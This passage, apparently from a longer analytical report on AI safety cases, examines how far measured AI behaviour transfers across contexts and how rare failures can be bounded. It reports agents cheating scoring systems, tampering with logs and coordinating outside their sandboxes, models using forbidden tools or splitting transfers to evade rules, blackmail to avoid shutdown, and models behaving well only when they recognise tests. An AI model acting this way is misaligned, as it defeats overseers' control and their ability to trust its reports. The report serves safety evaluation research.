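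Chen concludes that the procedure transfers to a new deployment but the numbers do not. A certificate applies to one version of a model in a measured setting, and the operator must repeat the trials after changing the model, the prompt, the rule or the way the agents work together. The results strongly support the conclusion about the numbers, but there is less evidence that the procedure transfers, because all the games are of one simple type. A company that repeats the procedure still has to assume that its trial environment resembles its real one, and Chen lists a gap between the two as something that could invalidate a certificate.

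### How much the assumptions can cost

Let H be the event that harm occurs and S the event that every listed assumption holds. Splitting the chance of harm into the two possibilities gives

$$P(H)=P(H\mid S)\,P(S)+P(H\mid \text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S).$$

No probability exceeds 1, so replacing P(S) and P(H | not S) with 1 can only make the right-hand side larger:

$$P(H)\le P(H\mid S)+P(\text{not }S).$$

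Suppose a developer proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the assumptions hold, and there is a one in a hundred chance that they don't. The overall chance of harm is then at most 0.010001, or about one in a hundred, and nearly all of that comes from the chance that the assumptions fail. Improving the proof from one in a million to one in a billion would lower this bound by about a hundredth of one percent, while halving the chance that the assumptions fail would lower it by almost half.

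The bound can be pessimistic because it treats harm as certain once an assumption fails. If a second safeguard keeps the chance of harm at one in a thousand even then, the total chance is about one in 90,000. So studying what happens when the assumptions fail may be more useful than refining the claim about what happens when they hold.

A long list of assumptions is also less likely to hold in full than any single assumption on it. The chance that at least one fails can be as high as the sum of their separate chances of failing. If each of the eight assumptions listed for the debate safety case had a 1% chance of failing, the total could be as high as 8%. A shorter list isn't necessarily better, since leaving an assumption out of a document doesn't make it more likely to be true.

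It also matters whether an assumption fails now and then or is false throughout. If a filter is down for a random 1% of requests, every customer is slightly exposed. If the 1% is instead the chance that the filter was never connected to one group of users, probably nobody is exposed, but otherwise the whole group is unprotected. Either way, the number in the bound is the same for each member of that group. Repeated use soon reveals a random fault, but a thousand successful tests on other users wouldn't show whether the filter covers this group.

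### Two assumptions that failed in 2026

The July evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face depended on keeping its agents isolated. About 1,200 agents each had a separate sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but they coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days.

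According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. So they could reach a real company and one another, and the scores weren't safe from interference. Treating the 1,200 runs as independent observations would have greatly overstated the evidence they provided. The debate safety case depends on the same kind of separation between runs.

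The agents themselves made the isolation fail. The chance that a sandbox holds depends partly on whether the model inside tries to get out, whereas an engineer can estimate the chance of a power cut without knowing what the lights would do. The bound still applies, since it doesn't require harm and failed assumptions to be independent. But a developer who estimates P(not S) from how often sandboxes fail by accident will underestimate it for the most dangerous models.

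The other failure was in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 discloses that the company's blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their replies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing the report, says the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped the kind of attacker in question.

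Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also depends on the search having flagged any concerning conversations.

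No harm seems to have followed from the missing classifiers, whereas the failed sandboxes led to a break-in at a real company. But the gap led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. Its February report, written while the gap was open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The analysis therefore left out the assumption that classifiers covered all the relevant traffic, and nobody could have given that assumption a probability. Anthropic adds that the discovery makes other unknown gaps of this kind more likely.

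### Whether conditional claims say anything

A critic could object that a developer can make almost any claim true by adding enough conditions. "The model won't sabotage code if it has no tendency to sabotage code" is true of every model. Less obvious versions are more likely to mislead people. A developer may promise that a model is safe as long as its safeguards work as intended, and after an accident the developer can say that the safeguards failed, so the claim was never wrong.

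One test of whether a claim is empty is whether somebody could check its assumptions without already knowing that its conclusion is true. The bank's claim passes, because a technician can see whether outside files reach the agent without knowing anything about the agent's motives. The debate safety case passes only in part. People can inspect the datacentre's connections and the retraining schedule, but nobody has a reliable way to check that the debaters aren't hiding strategies, so for now the claim about training is close to saying that the model is honest if training made it honest.

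Defenders of conditional claims can reply that developers can name, for each assumption, a person responsible for it, a signal that would show it failing, and what to do if it does. Chen's template includes duties of this kind, such as raising an alert when losses repeatedly fall on the same type of agent. After its own incidents, Anthropic expanded its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is still building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, so the people who run the test environments now share the responsibility.

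Monitoring lowers the chance that an assumption is false at any given moment, mostly by shortening the time until somebody notices. Suppose a filter stops covering some traffic once every two years. That traffic is uncovered 46% of the time if nobody notices for eleven months, but about 0.14% of the time if somebody notices within a day. A fast response doesn't make up for noticing late. The Next Web reports that Anthropic took 90 minutes to contain a separate case of contractors using models outside their assigned work, but the access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

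Monitors can also have blind spots where the failure they should detect occurs. The contractor traffic that ran without classifiers wasn't reviewed either. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem in time, since it discovered unintended internet access in its own evaluations only when OpenAI's incident prompted it to look back. An assumption's owner can reduce this risk by testing the monitor, for instance by sending through every route to the model a harmless request that the filter should block. No such test exists yet for the assumption that debaters don't hide good strategies, so its owner would first have to invent one.

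## How much measured behaviour changes with the context

A developer who lists the contexts a claim covers still has to decide which changes would make its test results out of date. A new version of the model clearly would, but it is less clear whether a tighter deadline or a renamed tool would. Researchers disagree about how far a propensity measured in one set of contexts carries over to another. Some think a developer can conclude little about new contexts without testing them too. Others think testers have been measuring the wrong quantity and that a better one would carry over.

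### Deadlines, threats and a change of name

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave 12 language models a task and two simulated tools, either of which could complete it. One tool was safe, and the other did something dangerous, such as gaining higher privileges on a computer without permission. The instructions forbade using the dangerous tool and described the harm it would cause. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which an AI copies itself or gathers resources.

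The safe tool always returns an error, along with an assurance that the agent did nothing wrong. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it hasn't used the forbidden tool after up to 12 turns, it gets a message pressuring it. This cycle repeats with stronger messages, up to 12 in total. The early messages come from automated systems and the last ones from executives or board members. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, financial losses or threats to replace the agent. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent calls the forbidden tool at any point.

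| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, innocuous tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

For the last column, the researchers changed only the forbidden tool's name, for example from `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` to `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. The tool did the same thing and the agent got the same warning about it, but o3 used it almost four times as often.

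The effect of pressure is harder to read from the table, because an agent under pressure also gets more chances to misuse the tool. The score without pressure covers one stretch of up to 12 turns, while the score under pressure covers up to 13 such stretches. If o3 had an independent 2.2% chance of misusing the tool in each stretch, it would do so at least once in 25% of scenarios even if pressure had no effect. The same calculation gives 47% for GPT-4o, almost exactly its score under pressure, and 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its score under pressure. The stretches aren't independent, since a model that refuses once in a scenario will probably refuse again. A cleaner comparison would send some agents 12 neutral messages.

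Other evidence also suggests that the pressure messages matter. For GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B, more than 90% of the misuse under the original names came immediately after a pressure message, and models often cited the pressure when explaining what they had done. The comparison between names is stronger evidence that a small change in context can greatly change a measured rate, because both versions give the agent the same number of chances for misuse.

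These figures all measure what a model does when the permitted tool fails and somebody keeps demanding results, so they aren't rates for ordinary work, where the tool usually functions.

The order of the models changes less than the rates do. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.64 between the scores with and without pressure, and 0.93 between the scores with the two sets of names. So the test without pressure gives some information about behaviour under pressure. But Gemini 2.0 Flash had the third-lowest score without pressure and the second-highest with it, so anyone who chose it for its low score would have been badly misled.

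### When two models change places

In a more recent comparison, which of two models behaved worse depended on the context. In September 2026, The Next Web reported results from the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the exercise the model had been given. But in OpenAI's simulation of its own employees' tasks, Astra had fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol.

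Both results can be right because the percentages have different denominators. The institute's rates are shares of runs in a simulated exercise where an attack was possible. The institute tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. To turn 29.2% into a rate for real use, a developer would need to know how often real tasks resemble the exercise and how often the classifiers would intervene. If one task in 10,000 resembled the exercise and no safeguard intervened, Astra would complete such an attack in about 3 of every 100,000 tasks.

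The institute's rates also mix propensity with capability, because they count completed attacks. If both models had attempted the attack in 30% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%. The models would then have the same propensity to attack despite a large difference in capability. Supporting a claim about propensity therefore also requires the number of attempts.

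Instructions also affect measured behaviour. In the institute's exercises with apparently accidental internet access, Astra attacked outside targets about thirty times as often when the instructions didn't mention that access as when they ruled it out more explicitly.

### Describing a transfer and making one

Giving a model the power to act is a larger change than rewording its instructions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get around it. Across 1,500 runs, two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same prompts and rules with and without a tool for making transfers.

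In one case, the prompt was a request to transfer $2,000, described as an internal correction. Without the tool, the model refused and cited the limit, but with it, the model sent two payments of $1,000. In a version of the bank that blocked forbidden transfers, the model tried to send the full $2,000 at once.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
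| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

The figures give the share of runs in which the model broke the rules or tried to. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly when they had no tools, but the results support this only for Llama. Without tools, Mistral's text broke the rules in 2% of the authority cases, 18% of the arithmetic cases and 18% of the emergency cases. In the emergency cases, Mistral broke the rules equally often when it had tools.

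Without a tool, a model can only describe a violation, so the comparison is between what a model writes and what it does. A developer still needs this comparison if its evidence comes from a chatbot but its product is an agent. Llama's violation rate was zero in text but up to 85% when it could act, so the chatbot evidence would have been useless.

The emergencies also suggest that pressure doesn't always change behaviour in the same direction. Of the kinds of pressure in Sehwag and colleagues' scenarios, deadlines led o3 to misuse tools most often. Llama broke the bank's rules far less in emergencies than in the baseline cases, while Mistral broke them more. The prompts differed in other ways too, but a tester who had studied only Llama or only Mistral would have guessed wrong about the other.

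### When the safe action becomes the harmful one

A model can fail by behaving well in one context and badly in another, but also by behaving the same way in both when it should change. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, took 351 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas for an AI and added an update that made the previously safe option harmful. For example, leaving a running process alone is usually wise, but not if the process turns out to be encrypting everyone's files.

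Twelve models answered each question with and without the update. Models that chose the right answer to the original question kept it after the update 32.4% of the time, on average. On similarly altered questions about everyday common sense, the figure was 15.1%. All 12 models did worse on the safety questions, though for Qwen3-32B the difference was under one percentage point.

Scores on the original questions did not predict which model would more often keep its old answer after the update. On questions about sharing scarce resources, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer 96% of the time and Qwen3-32B 93.6%. After the update, Llama kept the old answer in 90% of the cases it had originally got right, and Qwen in 13.7%.

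The models usually understood the update. Choi and Kwon had another model classify 121 written explanations of wrong answers. Ten of the eleven models examined took the update into account in every explanation. In 76% of all the explanations, the model wrote that it would refuse that kind of action whatever the situation. In others, the model dismissed the update as fabricated or manipulative. Dismissing it is a mistake in this test, where the update is always true, but a bank would want its agent to be suspicious of a sudden note explaining why deleting files is now right.

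These results complicate universal claims, because "the model never terminates a process" could be true in every context even if the model lets an attack run to completion. A monitor that blocks listed actions can miss the same harm. In 24 scenarios of this kind, standard guardrails that evaluated actions without the surrounding situation detected none of the harmful choices, while a checker that also had access to the system's state detected all 24. A safety case therefore has to define the harmful act partly by its circumstances, which makes the act harder to list and the claim harder to test.

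### From answers to actions, and from tests to other situations

These experiments bear on Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument against drawing conclusions about a model's safety from its answers to short written dilemmas. Such conclusions rely on two assumptions, which they call scaffold-generalisation and situation-generalisation. The first is that a model's answers generalise to what it does when a scaffold lets it act. The second is that results from the tested situations generalise to the other real situations that matter.

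They mainly dispute scaffold-generalisation. A questionnaire gives the model a paragraph that points out the moral issue, and may offer it four options. An agent instead receives a stream of messy information and builds long plans from small steps. It also reacts to the results of its earlier steps, and its scaffold may give it a memory and prompt it to plan. Any of these differences could change what the model does.

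Some of their evidence is about ability more than tendency. They cite a scaffold that raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which shows that scaffolds can affect a model's ability but doesn't show whether they make it less honest. Other studies they cite measure tendency more directly. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out as agents, without any jailbreak. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. In experiments by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, agents with harmless instructions used blackmail to avoid a shutdown in up to 96% of cases.

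Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools. The models said they weren't in over 99% of cases, but then used those tools in 10.5% to 79% of scenarios. So knowing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The result doesn't quite show that models mispredict their own behaviour, because they were asked what was allowed rather than what they would do.

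One of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's arguments against questionnaires also applies to agentic tests. They point out that models often change their answers after trivial changes of wording, so an answer can't reliably predict behaviour. But agents are sensitive to trivial changes too. The renamed tool altered o3's behaviour while the model was taking actions inside a scaffold. If this sensitivity disqualifies questionnaires, it also counts against any agentic test that uses one scaffold and one wording. They accept something close to this when they discuss training, because customers can build any scaffold around a model and good behaviour in the developer's own scaffold may not last. Replacing questionnaires with agentic tests therefore addresses only part of the first assumption and doesn't address the second.

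They also go too far when they call inferences from answers to agents' behaviour likely infeasible. A test that is always wrong by the same amount can still rank models correctly. Sheahan and Carroll's ranking of models on ordinary chats closely matched one from staged high-stakes scenarios, which suggests that chats carry some information about behaviour in other settings. But a developer can only correct a test's error after comparing it with a better test, and even a ranking can reverse, as it did for Astra and Sol. A chat test may help a developer choose which of two models to examine more closely, but it can't supply the ε for a claim about an agent.

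Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose checking a test by training a "model organism", a model with a known bad tendency, and seeing whether the test detects that tendency across different scaffolds and situations. A test that misses the planted tendency is clearly inadequate, but detecting it is fairly easy because the model organism isn't trying to hide it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that this check doesn't cover models that behave well in order to pass.

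### A gap that more test cases cannot close

A tester can respond to most differences between contexts by adding cases, such as tasks with deadlines if deadlines affect behaviour. Evaluation awareness is different because it depends on whether the model classifies the situation as a test, and every case the tester adds is a test.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and never does harm in those, but does harm 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real. Its measured rate of harm will be 0.1%. Suppose it also mistakes 5% of real situations for tests. Its rate in use will then be 9.5%, 95 times as high. The usual confidence interval covers only the error from drawing a limited sample, so running a million tests instead of a thousand would narrow the interval around 0.1% without bringing the estimate any closer to 9.5%.

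The 99% and 5% are realistic, close to the shares of traditional tests and real conversations, respectively, that GPT-5.2 classified as tests in OpenAI's 2026 study. The 10% is invented, and nobody has shown that a deployed model behaves so differently when it does not classify a conversation as a test. But the calculation shows why a low rate in recognisable tests is weak evidence against such a difference.

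If testers knew which cases the model had recognised as tests, they could look only at the others. In the example, they would find harm in 10% of those, which is the correct rate. In practice, testers search the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, but those signs may be missing even when it did. The unrecognised cases may also differ from real use in other ways. For example, they may be simpler.

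When a model recognises a test, the measured rate can rise as well as fall. During the institute's exercises with accidental internet access, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. A model that thinks a target is fake may attack it more readily, just as people shoot each other in video games. The rate in the exercise could then be higher than in the same situation if it were real. A developer who doesn't know the direction of the error can't treat the measured rate as an upper limit.

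More realistic test cases are the obvious remedy, and replaying real conversations is the best way so far to produce them. Replay works least well for the rare, dangerous situations that matter most. In *PropensityBench*, a tool fails repeatedly while increasingly senior people demand that the agent finish the job, which a current model could reasonably treat as suspicious. *PropensityBench* includes a kind of pressure called "evaluation awareness", but the term here refers to messages telling the agent that few of its actions are reviewed. Those messages led o3 to misuse tools in 8.5% of scenarios, the lowest figure for any of the six kinds of pressure. This could be because being watched has little effect on o3's behaviour, or because o3 treated the messages as odd.

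### Measuring a level in place of a rate

One response to rates that depend so heavily on context is to estimate the model's underlying propensity level instead. In the interval model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, an AI model is likely to do well on a task if its level, θ, falls within that task's band. This level should stay the same when the mix of tasks changes, even though test scores change.

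They illustrate this with a model that prefers red things to blue things and has to choose the pot with more money. In one task, the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, so even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. In another, the blue pot holds $200, and only a strong preference would. Liking blue does no harm in either task, so each band has an upper limit, b, but no lower one. Their formula then reduces to a single S-shaped curve:

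$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(a(b-\theta)).$$

Here a positive θ means a preference for red. If a is 2, θ is 1, and b is 0 for the $101 task and 2 for the $200 task, the model chooses correctly in 12% of $101 tasks and 88% of $200 tasks. The same model therefore scores 20% on a test where nine in ten tasks are $101 tasks, and 80% on a test where nine in ten are $200 tasks.

A tester who knows the bands can estimate θ from either test by finding the value that makes the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. With enough tasks, both estimates will be about 1. The estimate also predicts results on new tasks. If a blue pot with $150 has a limit of 1, the model should choose correctly half the time. A developer would want this from a propensity measure because it allows results from one set of contexts to be used to forecast behaviour in another.

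To check that θ responds to real changes, the researchers instructed models to be more or less biased, at seven strengths. For most combinations of model and trait, the estimated level followed the instruction closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. One exception was one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which barely responded to instructions about introversion, with a correlation of 0.12.

Adding ratings for propensities improved prediction slightly. The researchers first trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly from ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, then added the propensity ratings. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 360 questions, half of which the accompanying passage didn't answer,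 adding a rating of how much caution about claiming knowledge each question demanded raised the average AUROC for models with neutral instructions from 0.673 to 0.689.

They also used six existing benchmarks that were not designed to measure propensities. When the program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the propensity ratings added only 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had never seen, they added 0.019 (p = 0.0068), with gains for 10 of 12 models. The gain on unfamiliar benchmarks is encouraging because a rate is least useful there, but it amounts to about two more correct pairs in every hundred. The added inputs also seem to have been ratings of the questions, not the models' estimated levels. If so, the result supports the ratings more directly than it supports θ.

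*PropensityBench* offers a harder test of the idea, although Romero-Alvarado and colleagues didn't use it. Pressure fits their picture well because a stronger threat, like a smaller difference between the pots, allows a weaker bad tendency to produce the wrong choice. Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash misused tools at almost the same rate, 3.6% and 3.7%. If one level explained each model's behaviour, and both faced the same bands, they would have almost the same level and should misuse tools at similar rates under pressure, but those rates were 12.2% and 77.8%.

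The renamed tool is also a problem for a rubric about consequences. The tool's function, its warning and the reward for using it all stayed the same, so the rubric would put both versions in the same band and predict the same behaviour. One could move the renamed version to a different band after seeing the results, but the model would then fit those results without having predicted them.

A defender could answer that these scenarios involve several propensities, such as obedience and appetite for risk, and that two models can match on one and differ on another. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that a propensity may need two numbers per model, and they leave agents for future work. More numbers would fit the data better, but only a test in a new context can show whether they would predict behaviour there.

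*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026, extends the method from four propensities to 28, including need for power, conformity and Machiavellianism. It provides a written rubric for each propensity and 8,376 multiple-choice items in total, many of them set in high-risk work such as cybersecurity. GPT-4o wrote each item to fit an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then judged the item's band without seeing the intended one. On a seven-level scale, the two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

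Agreement was lowest for the items that separate a mild bias from none, where fewer than one in ten matched exactly. That is a limitation for safety work, which often has to detect weak tendencies. The comparison shows only that two language models applied a rubric in similar ways, since nobody knows the true band of any item.

The battery doesn't yet include an estimate of any AI system's level, and none of its 28 propensities is a readiness to sabotage. Its items are short questions with three options, so its results will depend on the same inference from answers to actions that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt. Researchers could test that inference by estimating several models' levels from the battery, publishing a forecast of how often each will use a forbidden tool under pressure, and only then running the models as agents.

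## Whether testing can show that a failure is rare enough

Even a perfectly realistic test covers only a small part of real use. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day. A developer who has seen no failures in testing still has to estimate how many to expect after release. Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software, and some concluded that testing alone couldn't solve it for the most critical systems. More recently, language model researchers have tried to learn more from each test.

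### What a clean record shows

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses, and that a developer runs n tests drawn from real use without seeing a failure. A model with that failure rate passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

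Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

Three million clean tests therefore support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. At the limit, that chance is 63% over a million uses and 95% over three million. Over a billion uses, a failure rate at that limit would produce a thousand failures on average. That many might be tolerable if each failure were an invented web search, but not if each were a flaw planted in a bank's software.

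Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a program will keep working if it has already run for a time t<sub>0</sub> without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that it survives a further time t is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

So the program has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Counting uses instead of hours gives the last column below.

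| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Average failures in a billion uses at that limit | Chance of no failure in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | 75% |
| 19 billion | 1 in 6.3 billion | 0.16 | 95% |

To be 95% sure that a billion uses will produce no failures, such an observer needs 19 billion tests without a failure. If a developer tests a model 1% as much as customers will later use it and finds no failures, the chance that customers will also see none is only about 1%.

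Someone who already has good reason to trust the program will be more optimistic, but little of that optimism comes from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a program needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and engineers can test it for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe it meets that requirement before they start testing.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion from aircraft requirements. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one failure in about ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one test system, and 114 years with 10,000 of them.

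They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Chatbots partly fit this exception because a developer can run many copies at once and generate a reply in seconds. A developer could realistically test three million single replies, but probably not three million twelve-hour coding tasks.

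Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made very long test runs feasible, so the doubt was now about other parts of the process, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. For language models, another model often does the marking. If it misses half of all failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as a well-hidden flaw in code, no number of clean tests can show that this kind is rare.

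### What other evidence can add

A good track record is limited evidence that the next model will be reliable enough. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about its success rate, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that it will succeed next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last ten models all met a very strict reliability target would have an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it with the next. This estimate assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

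Redundancy seems more promising, but how much it helps depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system uses the majority output, so it fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, its chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, that chance could be as high as one in a hundred.

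They also argue that nobody can show by testing that versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, engineers could run the system for a century and most likely never see two versions fail together. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found many more shared failures than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

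The same problem arises when a developer pairs a model with a monitor. Suppose the model sabotages one task in 10,000 and, in tests, the monitor misses one in 1,000 sabotaged tasks. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected sabotage in ten million tasks. That figure is far too low if the model mostly commits the kinds of sabotage that are hardest to notice.

Littlewood and Strigini expect a good track record combined with long testing to give more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. In their later article, they give more weight to evidence that a program has no faults, such as a proof. A program with a 90% chance of having no faults has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however many times it is used, whereas a program that fails on average once in a million uses will probably fail within a few million. A language model that gives every possible output some probability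 can't be free of faults in this sense, though a simple monitor that blocks listed actions could be.

Fixing a fault can also make earlier test results unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, so engineers must then see a long period without failures before they can trust it again. This is serious for language models, because retraining one to remove a bad behaviour can change its other behaviours.

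Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, engineers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so they had to build separate safety mechanisms around it. This seems the most useful lesson for AI agents, as long as nobody simply assumes that the separate mechanisms fail independently.

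### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only whether a model failed ignores how close it came. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use this extra information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that no test has yet produced. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of m queries from the distribution that the model will meet in deployment.
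2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's reply shows the bad behaviour. This is possible even if none of the replies so far has shown it, because the model's own word probabilities give the chance of a particular harmful reply.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
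5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in N would exceed, which is −(log N + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which gives a straight line far enough into the tail.

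This means −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose it halves each time, and that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 9 million and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 3,000. Extending the line gives 1.8% for one in 10,000 and 14% for one in 100,000. A developer who generated one reply to each of a thousand queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but could still use the method to estimate that the worst of 100,000 queries will probably produce harm about one time in seven.

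This claim about the worst query among N draws lies between a claim about the average query and a claim about every query. Unlike the average, the worst query gets worse as use grows. But the claim doesn't cover contexts too rare to appear among the N draws, or an attacker who changes queries after seeing the replies.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

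The forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, those off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of over 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so a large relative error could be a small absolute one. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which forecasts to distrust.

Most of those experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence, which leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each query and checked whether each one contained a key word. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing the key word.

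They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. For the worst prompt, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average. A developer most needs a forecast when no test prompt has yet raised the probability of the bad answer above one half. In those cases the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve method.

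Nobody has checked such a forecast at the scale of real deployment. The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and Jones and colleagues concede that their simulated deployments were small enough to serve as test sets themselves. They argue that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation. The added distance on the graph is indeed small, but the argument assumes that the unobserved part of the tail follows the same pattern as the rest.

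### When the tail bends

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines that assumption and shows that the forecast needs two conditions to hold. The tail must stay straight all the way to the size of the deployment, and the test queries must include the kinds that turn out worst. Even when both conditions hold, chance variation in the few highest scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high, which may help explain why most of the earlier errors were overestimates.

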